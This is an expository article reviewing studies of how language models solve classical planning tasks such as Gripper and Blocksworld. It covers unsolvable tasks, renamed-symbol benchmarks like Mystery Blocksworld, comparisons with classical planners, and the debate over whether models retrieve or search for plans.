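Self-Refine, the method designed to catch mistakes, couldn't help with the common ones because the model was allowed to criticise only things it could check mechanically, such as wrong names, the wrong number of arguments, and bad formatting. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues set this limit because earlier work had found models unreliable at judging whether their own plans would work. A draft that had the robot pick up two balls with the same hand could therefore pass unchanged.

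Over all domains, 83 per cent of the successful offline plans were as short as possible. The Gripper descriptions included an instruction to minimise the total cost, and every action cost one unit, so using both hands lowered the total. In 2024, only two of GPT-4's seven successful plans on Grippers were optimal.

### Tasks with no solution

In one of the two unsolvable Gripper tasks, the robot had no usable hand, and in the other, a room was locked. The prompt specified what the models should write if a task had no solution.

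In the offline condition, the models attempted each unsolvable task 24 times. They recognised that the task with no free hand was unsolvable 13 times, but never did so for the locked-room task. Those 13 were more than half of the 22 correct detections in 240 offline attempts across five domains. Including the online attempts, the models made 32 correct detections in 360 attempts, or 8.9 per cent. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash made 27 of the 32.

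The task with no free hand may have been easier because the usual plan fails at the first pick, whichever ball or hand the model chooses. A locked door affects only actions that go through it, so a model has to notice that its route uses that door. The models made the opposite mistake, calling a solvable task unsolvable, only once in 1,440 attempts. So they were not guessing when they called a task unsolvable, but they did so only when the reason was very obvious.

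Part of the reluctance may come from the offline prompt, which told models that were unsure to "make the safest progress" and to prefer actions they could justify from the description. A model could reasonably take this as an instruction to write some actions even if it doubted that the task was solvable. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the online condition had different instructions and did no better.

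The agents did worse on Gripper. In twelve online attempts at the task with no free hand, no agent declared it unsolvable, although the same four models had identified the problem in about half of their offline attempts. In other domains, GPT-4o in the simplest agent design did correctly declare four tasks unsolvable. Across all domains, about nine in ten of the agents' failures on unsolvable tasks ended when the agent tried an impossible action.

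### Acting one step at a time

An online agent had nine tools. Seven supplied information, such as the goal, the rules or the current state. One carried out an action, and the last ended the attempt. A successful action returned only a confirmation and a step count, so the agent had to keep track of where the balls were or use a tool to look them up. An impossible action ended the attempt at once. The instructions included this rule and advised the agent to check the state whenever it was unsure.

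The simplest design was ReAct, in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning before each use of a tool. Reflexion added a second model call that wrote a short lesson after each badly formed request, such as one with a misspelled object name. The third design, Critic, had a second copy of the model approve or reject each action before the agent took it. Neither addition improved on ReAct for any of the four models. The critic had access only to the same history as the agent, not to the state. Its rejections mostly used up the agent's allowance of steps.

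Over the five domains combined, every model did worse as an online ReAct agent than with direct prompting offline. Working online should not have been harder, because an agent could request all the information in the offline description, write a complete plan, and then carry it out. For four balls this takes 16 tool calls (four for information, eleven actions and one to finish), or 27 if the agent also checks the state before every action, and the agent was allowed 33. On Gripper, 59 of the 96 online attempts at solvable tasks ended in an impossible action, and only one failed in any other way.

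Over all domains, only 7.3 per cent of the agents' actions came after they had checked the state since their previous action. In 58 per cent of the attempts that included any action, they never checked at all. An agent can do without checks in Gripper if it remembers its own actions, because nothing happens by chance and it can work out the state perfectly. But the agents often had the state wrong or didn't apply the rules to it, and a check before the step that made them fail would have given them a chance to notice.

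Failing to look doesn't explain why the agents did worse than the offline models, which couldn't look at anything. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan. The Gripper results give this idea some support, because a sensible next action in Gripper rarely depends on having worked out the rest of the plan, and the gap between offline and online success there was the smallest of the five domains. It was nine percentage points, compared with 23 in Blocksworld, the largest. However, the offline and online averages cover different prompting methods, so the exact size of the gap doesn't mean much.

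### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no Gripper scores for reasoning models from those years. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, on five other domains. Of these, Elevator, from the 2000 planning competition, was the most similar to Gripper. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) covers Gripper, but its models had to write one program for the whole domain instead of a plan for each task.

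In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested much stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on eight domains. Gripper was not one of these domains, but the prompt included a Gripper task and its plan to show the model what an answer should look like.

Some of the valid plans in that study had more than 200 actions, while the hardest Gripper task from 1998 needs 125. Models that can write such long plans would probably have little trouble carrying ten balls between two rooms. Their performance on tasks that need no action, or have no solution, is harder to predict. o1-preview had already solved every Grippers task that required action, but it failed the one task that required none.

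## Scrambled names and comparison with dedicated planners

A reader can guess much of how Gripper works from words such as *pick*, *carry* and *free*, without reading any preconditions. Language models train on many texts in which people pick things up, carry them and put them down, so a model might write a plausible plan from the words alone. *Obfuscation* removes these cues by replacing each action, fact and object name with the same unrelated word or random string throughout, while leaving everything else unchanged.

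Here is Gripper's *drop* action with its ordinary names:

```
(:action drop
  :parameters (?ball ?room ?hand)
  :precondition (and (ball ?ball) (room ?room) (gripper ?hand)
                     (carry ?hand ?ball) (at-robby ?room))
  :effect (and (at-ball ?ball ?room) (free ?hand)
               (not (carry ?hand ?ball))))
```

And here is the same action with random ones:

```
(:action q7fd
  :parameters (?x1 ?x2 ?x3)
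  :precondition (and (zk2 ?x1) (wu9 ?x2) (hb4 ?x3)
                     (nr6 ?x3 ?x1) (jy3 ?x2))
  :effect (and (pt8 ?x1 ?x2) (cm5 ?x3)
               (not (nr6 ?x3 ?x1))))
```

In the scrambled version of Gripper, `carry` becomes `nr6`, `free` becomes `cm5`, and so on. The variables also need new names, because `?hand` would reveal what the action involves. If `ball1`, `roomb` and `left` become `e5`, `a2` and `d8`, the step that puts the first ball down in the second room is `q7fd e5 a2 d8`. The four-ball task still has 256 states, and its shortest plan still has 11 actions. A program can translate a model's plan back into the original names and check it with VAL.

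The renamed file contains everything a planner needs. `q7fd` makes `nr6` false and `cm5` true, and the renamed *pick* does the reverse. A careful reader could work out from this that each action undoes the other, which the ordinary names make obvious.

Renaming the objects and actions in a task makes no difference to a classical planner, because it treats names as arbitrary labels. If a language model solves the original tasks but not the renamed ones, it must have been relying on the words. The argument for testing models this way concludes that the model's success on the original tasks wasn't really planning. That conclusion is doubtful. The words may have helped the model recall a plan it had seen, but they may also just have made the rules easier to follow.

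### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

The best-known tests of this kind come from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam (2022) objected that most claims about language models' planning abilities rested on everyday tasks, where planning is hard to distinguish from retrieval. PlanBench instead uses domains like those in the planning competitions. Its main test has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks. *Mystery Blocksworld* is the same domain with the names replaced.

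Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, used two versions of Mystery Blocksworld, one with misleading names and one with random names. These are GPT-4's results when the prompt described the tasks in English sentences, as the number of valid plans out of 600:

| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
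| No example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One worked example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| One example that tracks the state at every step | 214 | 54 | not reported |

GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary tasks and almost none of the renamed ones. Older models did worse on both. The state-tracking example barely changed the score with ordinary names but doubled it with misleading ones, so part of GPT-4's trouble seems to have been keeping track of unfamiliar facts.

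GPT-4's score also fell when ordinary Blocksworld was written in PDDL instead of English, with the names unchanged. It dropped from 206 to 75 with an example and from 210 to 106 without one. A drop after renaming is therefore only one sign of a more general dependence on how a task is written.

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that language models could not plan by themselves but could help a program that can. They gave the models' plans, valid or not, to LPG, a classical planner that repairs a faulty plan step by step. On average, LPG needed fewer search steps when it started from these plans than from a random or empty plan. So the failed plans contained something useful, which the share of valid plans doesn't measure.

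In 2024 the group tested o1, later publishing the results in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, o1 solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, compared with 62.6 per cent for the best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B. On Mystery Blocksworld o1 solved 52.8 per cent, while the conventional models still solved almost none. The benchmark had been public for two years, so the researchers also made a new randomised version in case o1 had seen the old one in training.

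Without meaningful names, o1 still solved more than half of the tasks, which is hard to explain if it relied only on the words. Its performance did drop after the renaming, as GPT-4's did, so both models fail the test if any drop counts against planning.

### Whether a planner has to be indifferent to names

Names don't affect classical planners because of how people build them, but it isn't obvious that everything that plans must share this property. A person who had to write a Gripper plan with `q7fd` and `nr6` instead of *drop* and *carry* would surely be slower and would probably make more mistakes, but nobody would conclude that the person couldn't plan. How much worse people would do with scrambled names is an open question. Valmeekam and colleagues tested people only on ordinary Blocksworld, where people did much better than the models.

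Models that write out their reasoning also write more when the names are changed. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, typically needs 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld task, far more than for an ordinary one. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) replaced the names in Blocksworld with random English words. The output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 grew by about 80 per cent on average, and its success rate fell from 89 to 56 per cent. The success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 92 to 44 per cent.

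A small loss of accuracy at each step can cause a fall of that size. If mistakes are independent, lowering the accuracy of each action from 99 to 95 per cent cuts the success rate on 11-action plans from about 90 to 57 per cent, which is close to DeepSeek-R1's fall. GPT-4's fall, from 34 to 4 per cent with one example and misleading names, requires a larger loss, from about 91 to 75 per cent per action. These figures are rough, because the real tasks vary in length and a reasoning model can catch some of its own mistakes, but they suggest that the success rate on whole plans overstates how much worse a model has become at choosing the next action.

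Accumulated slips can't explain all the failures, though. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 wrote less for the sets of random words on which it failed most often, although it wrote more in a simpler grid-walking task. Letting the models try up to three times, with a program pointing out the errors, raised DeepSeek-R1's score on the renamed tasks from 56 to 80 per cent, but o4-mini's only from 44 to 52. If o4-mini's failures had been only slips, the feedback should have helped it more.

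Obadinma and Zhu also tested whether the models had understood the renamed rules by asking DeepSeek-R1 to guess what each of a set of especially confusing names stood for. It recovered most of the meanings, even for sets of names it had failed to plan with. When the researchers replaced the confusing names with its guesses, it solved most of the tasks. So it could work out the rules when that was all it had to do, but often failed when it had to work them out and plan at the same time. This fits the idea that familiar words make rules easier to follow. It doesn't rule out memorization, because familiar words would also help the model recall any plans it had memorized.

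Random words hurt performance less than specially chosen ones, although neither set gives any information about the rules. A low score on renamed tasks may therefore reflect interference from the new words as well as the loss of the old ones. Random strings like `q7fd` should cause less of this interference, but they are harder to copy and remember.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, on 40 Blocksworld tasks, replacing a growing share of the action and fact names with labels such as `act3` and `pred7`. The model solved 27 tasks with the original names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. Because the tasks were otherwise the same each time, differences in the number of blocks or the length of the shortest plan can't explain the fall.

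Qwen never refused to answer. The extra failures were plans with malformed or impossible actions. A plan also counted as wrong if it used a name that wasn't in the renamed file, so a model that reasoned correctly and then wrote *stack* instead of `act3` would have failed. Answers were also limited to 2,048 tokens, about a tenth of what QwQ-32B typically used on Mystery Blocksworld. If renaming makes a task require longer reasoning, a tight limit makes renaming look more harmful than it is.

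Success on renamed tasks is easier to interpret than failure, because the meanings of the original names can't have helped the model unless it worked out what those names were. Failure might be due to reliance on remembered plans, difficulty in following the rules, interference from the new words or too little room to reason.

### PlanBench in 2026

Some models now succeed on nearly all of PlanBench. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a paper they have since updated with newer models, gave four of its domains to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Working without a planner, the models solved the following percentages:

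| Model | Depots | Logistics | Logistics, misleading names | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.3 | 49.3 | 7.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.2 | 96.8 | 97.5 | 97.0 |

The misleading names in Logistics made no visible difference for Gemini 3 Flash. PlanBench can hardly measure further improvement in a model that already scores 97 per cent, and its tasks have been public long enough that the model may have trained on them.

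The figures for GPT-5.4 are hard to trust. It averaged 27.8 per cent on the four domains, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6. La Malfa and colleagues don't say how much reasoning they had GPT-5.4 do before it answered, and a low setting might explain the gap. The grading adds more uncertainty. The researchers had GPT-5-mini judge whether each plan, including its own, matched a stored answer, rather than executing the plans. When they repeated the judging on the same set of GPT-5.4's plans, the PlanBench scores varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. That variation is too small to explain the difference between the two models, but using a language model as the judge is a poor way to grade problems that a short program can check exactly.

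GPT-5.4 did far better when it only had to write the problem in PDDL and pass it to a classical planner, with up to four rounds of generation and correction. With the planner, it solved every task in Logistics, Logistics with misleading names and Mystery Blocksworld, and 90 per cent in Depots. When it planned alone, it solved only 7 per cent of the Logistics tasks with misleading names. As with DeepSeek-R1's guesses, the model could extract the rules from a renamed description much more reliably than it could plan with them.

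### A direct comparison with classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues ran a more demanding test with much better grading. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen a solution in training. Many tasks are far larger than PlanBench's. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench.

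The other domains are Childsnack (making sandwiches and serving them to children, some with allergies), Floortile (robots painting a floor in a pattern), Miconic (the elevator domain from 2000), Rovers (planetary vehicles collecting samples and sending back data), Sokoban (pushing boxes to marked squares), Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts at a gate) and Transport (delivering packages by vehicle).

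Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common errors. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write a search program or call a planner. VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length. The models were compared with three classical planners: LAMA, which earlier studies of language models had often used, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track at the 2023 planning competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

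The table gives the number of tasks solved, out of 45 per domain. For the two models, the first number is for ordinary names and the second for random strings. The planners have one number because renaming doesn't affect them.

| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
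| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| Total | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, and GPT-5 did about as well as LAMA. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved three fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu but more than the other two planners. A few years earlier, GPT-4 could solve about a third of the tasks with five blocks or fewer. In the new test, GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random ones.

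Gemini's lead depends heavily on the choice of domains. It solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu across Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat a simple pattern. In the other six domains together it solved 156, fewer than any of the three planners (Scorpion Maidu solved 181). The planners also have different strengths, and using the best of the three in each domain would solve 253 tasks. The result refutes the claim that language models can't solve hard planning problems without outside help, but it doesn't establish that they are now better planners in general.

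Other models lost more from renaming. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 tasks to 93, a loss of 41 per cent, and GPT-5 lost 26 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro lost 13 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 per cent. Models that solved more tasks with ordinary names didn't always lose less. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 of them, many fewer than GPT-5, but lost only 12 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so some of its losses may come from running out of tokens.

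The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. DeepSeek-R1 takes more than 1,000 GiB of memory, over 125 times the 8 GiB each planner had. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time even where they solve as many tasks. The planners' memory limit and 30-minute time limit are reasonable for a competition, but a planner with a language model's resources might have solved more tasks. For a company that already has its problem in PDDL, a classical planner would usually be the sensible first choice.

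### The four domains that Gemini recognised

Removing the names doesn't necessarily hide which domain a task comes from. Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning that it often identified a renamed domain from the structure of its rules. For example, it might identify Sokoban from rules in which something moves around a grid and pushes objects. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

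Once the model has recognised Sokoban, it can translate the random strings back into words and use anything it has learned about the game. The tasks were new, so it still has no stored answer. But its success in these four domains is weaker evidence that it can plan with meaningless symbols, because it has worked out what the symbols mean.

Renaming reduced Gemini's total by seven tasks in the domains it recognised and by seven in the four it didn't. In the recognised group, it lost three tasks in Blocksworld, seven in Floortile and one in Sokoban, but gained four in Transport. In the unrecognised group, it lost four in Childsnack and one in each of the remaining domains, and still solved 134 renamed tasks. If Gemini could solve renamed tasks only by recognising the domain, it should have done much worse in the unrecognised group. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability can't be reduced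 to recalling the domain, and the evidence for this is good.

It is less clear that recognition made no difference. The other models' results suggest that renaming does more harm in the four domains that Gemini recognised (tasks solved with ordinary names → with random names):

| Model | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |
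| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |

DeepSeek-R1 lost three quarters of its successes in the first group and a quarter in the second, while GPT-5 lost 41 and 17 per cent. If the domains in the first group are simply harder without meaningful names, we might expect Gemini to lose more there too, and it may have avoided this by recognising them. It may also just be a better planner, and we can't tell from the totals which explanation is right. Chance also plays a part, since renaming presumably didn't make Transport easier. With one attempt per task, a change of four in either direction means little.

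Written reasoning may omit some of what influences an answer, so a domain that Gemini never named could still have resembled something from its training. All eight domains come from a published competition. Of the 134 successes, 84 came from Childsnack and Spanner, where repeating one short pattern solves much of a task. The results are therefore consistent with models applying methods learned from similar problems, rather than recalling finished plans. Such methods could also solve new tasks under random names.

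### Shortest plans and Gripper

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so their comparison doesn't cover optimal planning, where they expect classical planners to keep a decisive advantage. Some of the models' plans were clearly too long. In Miconic, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 actions. LAMA solved all 45 Miconic tasks with plans of at most 1,438 actions, so GPT-5's plan was at least 291 actions longer than necessary. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that the models produced valid plans of up to 1,194 steps, but in the original study that number is the length of LAMA's longest plan in Blocksworld and in Rovers.

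In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. Suppose the goal is to have the top block of a five-block tower on the table and the other four stacked as before. Two actions are enough, but taking the whole tower apart takes eight, and rebuilding the lower four blocks takes six more. VAL accepts both the 2-action and the 14-action plan, so a table of solved tasks doesn't distinguish between them.

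The test domains didn't include Gripper. It would have added little to the comparison, because modern classical planners solve it almost instantly when any valid plan is acceptable. None of these studies reports how well a language model solves Gripper when its actions are renamed, and the large 2026 test of older models renamed only the objects.

Gripper would be easy to rename, but a strong model might well still recognise it, because it has only three actions and has been in circulation since 1998. A better test would combine random names with a task that the usual plan doesn't solve, such as the one where the right hand is out of use. The only clue would be one missing line in a long list of meaningless ones, and a model that recognised Gripper and wrote the standard plan would miss it.

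## Recalled plans, learned routines and search

A language model could produce a correct Gripper plan in at least three ways. It could *recall* a plan from its training text, perhaps changing the names. It could follow a *routine*, a fixed procedure that solves every task in the domain without comparing alternatives. Or it could *search*, generating several courses of action, working out where each one leads and choosing among them. All three can produce the same eleven lines, so we can't determine which one a model used by running its plan through VAL.

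The routine for Gripper takes only a few lines:

```
while any ball is in rooma:
    if the robot is in roomb, move to rooma
    pick any ball in rooma with the left hand
    if another ball is in rooma, pick it with the right hand
    move to roomb
    drop whatever the robot is holding
```

Each pass takes one or two balls out of `rooma` and brings none back, so the loop always ends with every ball in `roomb`. The robot carries two balls on every trip, or one if only one is left, so the plan is as short as possible. The same loop works for any number of balls. It takes whichever ball comes first, so it never compares balls or trips. It also gives the correct empty plan when the balls are already in `roomb`, the kind of task that o1-preview got wrong.

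If a model used only one of these methods, its answers on altered tasks should show which one. The table below assumes that the routine handles extra deliveries in the simplest way. It takes the next two balls on its list, delivers each to its own room, and starts on any balls that have to come back only after delivering the others.

| Change to the task | Recalled plan | Routine | Search for a shortest plan |
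| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More balls | Fails beyond the sizes in the training text | Works at any size, apart from slips | Works, but the effort grows fast if every ball counts as different |
| New names | Fails unless the model recognises the domain | Works once the model knows which action is which | Works from the rules alone |
| Four balls to B, two back to A | Leaves two balls in the wrong room | 16 actions | 15 actions |
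| Two balls to B, two to C | Takes all four to B | 11 or 13 actions, depending on the order of the list | 11 actions |
| No usable hand | Usual plan, which fails at the first pick | Usual plan, which fails at the first pick | Runs out of states and reports that there is no solution |

In the three-room task, listing the balls in random order puts the matching ones together one time in three, so a single 11-action plan means little.

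These predictions are for models that use only recall, a learned routine or search, but a model can combine them. A better routine could sort the balls by destination before loading, and never have the robot leave a room empty-handed if a ball there belongs elsewhere. It would produce plans of 11 and 15 actions without any search. *GenePlan* (2026) describes a system that produces tuned routines of this kind. A language model writes a population of Python programs for a domain, and the system runs them on training tasks and drops the ones with the worst plans before the next round. The average cost was $1.82 per domain. The system compares alternatives while developing the program, so the finished program doesn't need to compare them when it runs.

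Changing the names isn't a clean test either, because a model may translate them back. When Obadinma and Zhu asked o4-mini to translate the names back in one of their scrambled domains, its success rate rose from 60 to 98 per cent.

### Language models that write the routine

GPT-4 could write routines like this in 2023. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, gave it the PDDL file of a domain and two example tasks. They asked it to summarise the domain, describe a simple strategy that needed no search, and then write the strategy as a Python program. If they left out the words about search, GPT-4 often proposed a search program. When the program failed on a training task, they gave GPT-4 an error report and let it try again, up to four times. They then ran the program on 30 new tasks. They repeated this procedure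 ten times for each of seven domains.

In Gripper, the training tasks had 20 to 30 objects and the new ones had 60 to 80. GPT-4's programs solved 90 per cent of the new tasks. Each program nearly always solved either all of them or none, so nine out of ten programs probably worked. The figure fell to 50 per cent without error reports, and to 10 per cent when labels such as `predicate1` replaced the names. In the latter case, one program solved every task and nine solved none. GPT-3.5 did not solve any of the tasks.

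The Gripper program that Silver and colleagues print is cruder than the loop above. For each ball, the robot moves to the ball's room, picks it up with the first hand, moves to the goal room and drops it. The program adds a move even if the robot is already in the right room, so every ball takes four actions, and four balls take 16 instead of 11. However, the program looks up where each ball is and where it belongs, so it would solve the two-way task (in 24 actions instead of 15) and the task with two balls for each of two rooms (in 16 instead of 11). A valid plan for either task is therefore not evidence of search, and only the plan's length is informative. The program would break if the first hand were out of use, because it never checks whether that hand is available. It would also break if the objects were renamed, because it finds the balls by names that start with "ball".

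When asked for plans directly in the same year, GPT-4 solved only 12 of 20 Grippers tasks without an example. The two studies used different tasks, and the programs benefited from error reports, but GPT-4 does seem to have been better at stating a method than at carrying it out without a Python interpreter to keep track of which gripper was full.

GPT-4 did badly in two domains that also have simple routines. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor collecting spanners to tighten nuts, and GPT-4 repeatedly treated the corridor as two-way. In Miconic, its programs solved 1 per cent of the tasks. This version of Miconic has several buildings, each with its own elevator, and the only way to tell which floors share a building is from the file's list of which floors are above which. PG3, an earlier program that searches for routines without a language model, solved every task in both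 domains. Silver and colleagues thought the next generation of language models would probably manage Miconic.

More recent systems do better on average. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* reports programs that solve 82 per cent of tasks across 17 domains. The model corrects an outline of its strategy before writing any code.

In *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead had models reduce a domain to a handful of features, from which a separate solver could derive the routine. For Gripper, GPT-5.2 proposed the number of undelivered balls and three yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is holding a ball, whether it is in a room with a ball to collect, and whether it is in the right room for a ball it holds. These features do not name individual balls, which removes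 the symmetry that defeated the planners of 1998.

The features don't record whether a hand is free, though. A policy of picking up another ball whenever there is one would eventually require a pickup with both hands full, so a policy that works for any number of balls has to make the robot carry one at a time. GPT-5.2's abstractions solved 85 per cent of the Gripper test tasks when the researchers allowed up to ten rounds of correction, and none without correction. With correction, Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 per cent, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 5 per cent and Qwen3 solved none. On Miconic, again with several buildings, GPT-5.2 solved 40 per cent and the other models solved none.

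These lower figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's 90 per cent from 2023 because the tasks were different. The four models had to write in an unusual formal notation, and by far their most common error was an abstraction for which the solver could find no solution. All four scored zero in Spanner, partly because the notation can't express "walk to the next spanner" when the walk takes more than one step. GPT-5.2 also often assumed, as GPT-4 had, that the corridor could be walked in both directions.

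### The argument that models only retrieve

The best-known argument that language models can't plan comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group built PlanBench. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a giant memory that doesn't store things exactly. On this view, a model asked for a plan retrieves something that resembles plans for similar questions.

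One argument that language models don't work out plans is that they do a fixed amount of computation for each token, whatever the question. A hard planning problem takes more computation than an easy one, so a system that answers both at the same pace can't be working them out.

Planning requires knowing what actions are available and how people usually go about things, and then assembling this knowledge into a sequence whose steps don't interfere with each other. Language models are very good at supplying the knowledge. A model's plan for a wedding reads well, but nobody formally checks whether it would work. In domains where steps do interfere, only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans worked on average. When Kambhampati's group relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered, the models' plans improved, which suggests that the models had struggled to assemble the steps.

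For anyone who solves problems by reasoning, checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. There is no reason to expect this of a model that only retrieves answers. The group tested GPT-4 on graph-colouring problems, in which the solver has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and went on to a wrong one.

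*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that training a model on more plans wouldn't answer the objection, because fine-tuning merely turns planning into retrieval from memory. The sharp drop in performance on renamed tasks, which the group had already found with Mystery Blocksworld, supports this argument.

Kambhampati and colleagues still see a use for language models in planning. In their *LLM-Modulo* design, a model proposes a plan and outside programs such as VAL check it. If it fails, the model uses their feedback to try again. Any plan the checkers accept is correct, because they are reliable even though the model isn't. But the design can't guarantee a plan, since the model may never propose a correct one.

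### Teaching a routine by example

If models only retrieve, showing them a routine shouldn't help much beyond tasks that look like the examples. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on about the easiest Blocksworld tasks there are. All the blocks start on the table, and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The routine is to pick up each block in turn, from the second-lowest upwards, and put it on the stack, which takes 38 actions for 20 blocks. The tasks had between 3 and 20 blocks, and the worked examples only small stacks. The table gives the percentage of 261 tasks that each model solved:

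| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No example | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Examples that track the state | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Examples of a method for all of Blocksworld | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Examples of a method for single stacks only | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. A model that had learned the routine should apply it to the fifteenth block as it did to the third. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns.

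They also say that only the narrowest prompt kept anything like its full benefit, and their own figures don't bear this out. The method for all of Blocksworld did nearly as well with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and better with Claude 3 Opus. That method takes every stack apart and then builds the goal from the table. (Stechly and colleagues say that it never needs more than twice the shortest plan. This holds only if it leaves alone the blocks that are already where they belong. Otherwise it can take far longer, as with the five-block tower described earlier.)

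Stechly and colleagues used arithmetic to test whether models know the method but make slips that add up over a long plan. Five models each answered all 118 possible one-digit sums correctly, but the model they tested on long expressions made of such sums often failed. They argue that accumulated error therefore can't explain the failures. I think they overlook one kind of error. Someone who does every sum correctly can still lose their place in a long expression, and isolated sums don't test for that.

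### Fresh tasks and long plans

Later results count against the claim that models retrieve their plans only if "retrieval" means recalling finished plans. Such recall can't explain the long valid plans that models wrote for tasks Corrêa and colleagues had newly generated. Most of these successes are compatible with retrieval if the word also covers recalling a routine and applying it to new objects. But the claim is then much weaker, because a person who packs boxes by a familiar method is also retrieving in this sense, and we would normally say that the person knows how to do the job.

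The argument about computation has weakened the most. It holds for a single token, but a reasoning model writes more tokens for harder problems and so does more computation on them. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this in a footnote, objecting that written reasoning changes the original question. That objection was fair for examples written by people, who supply part of the solution, but it is weaker when the model writes the intermediate text itself.

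The evidence from renaming has also become mixed. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write programs for whole domains, as Silver and colleagues did. The programs solved more competition problems than classical planners did within the same time and memory. The researchers were surprised that the models sometimes did better when meaningless symbols replaced the names, so that `(at dog kitchen)` became `(p2 o1 o3)`. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models depend on familiar words, though it happened only in some cases and nobody has explained it.

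It is still worth checking a language model's plans with VAL, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on about a third of the newly generated tasks and the check takes almost no computation.

### Domains with and without an easy routine

How strongly a correct plan indicates search depends on the domain. In Gripper, the easy routine also gives the shortest plans, so a model could score perfectly on standard tasks without searching.

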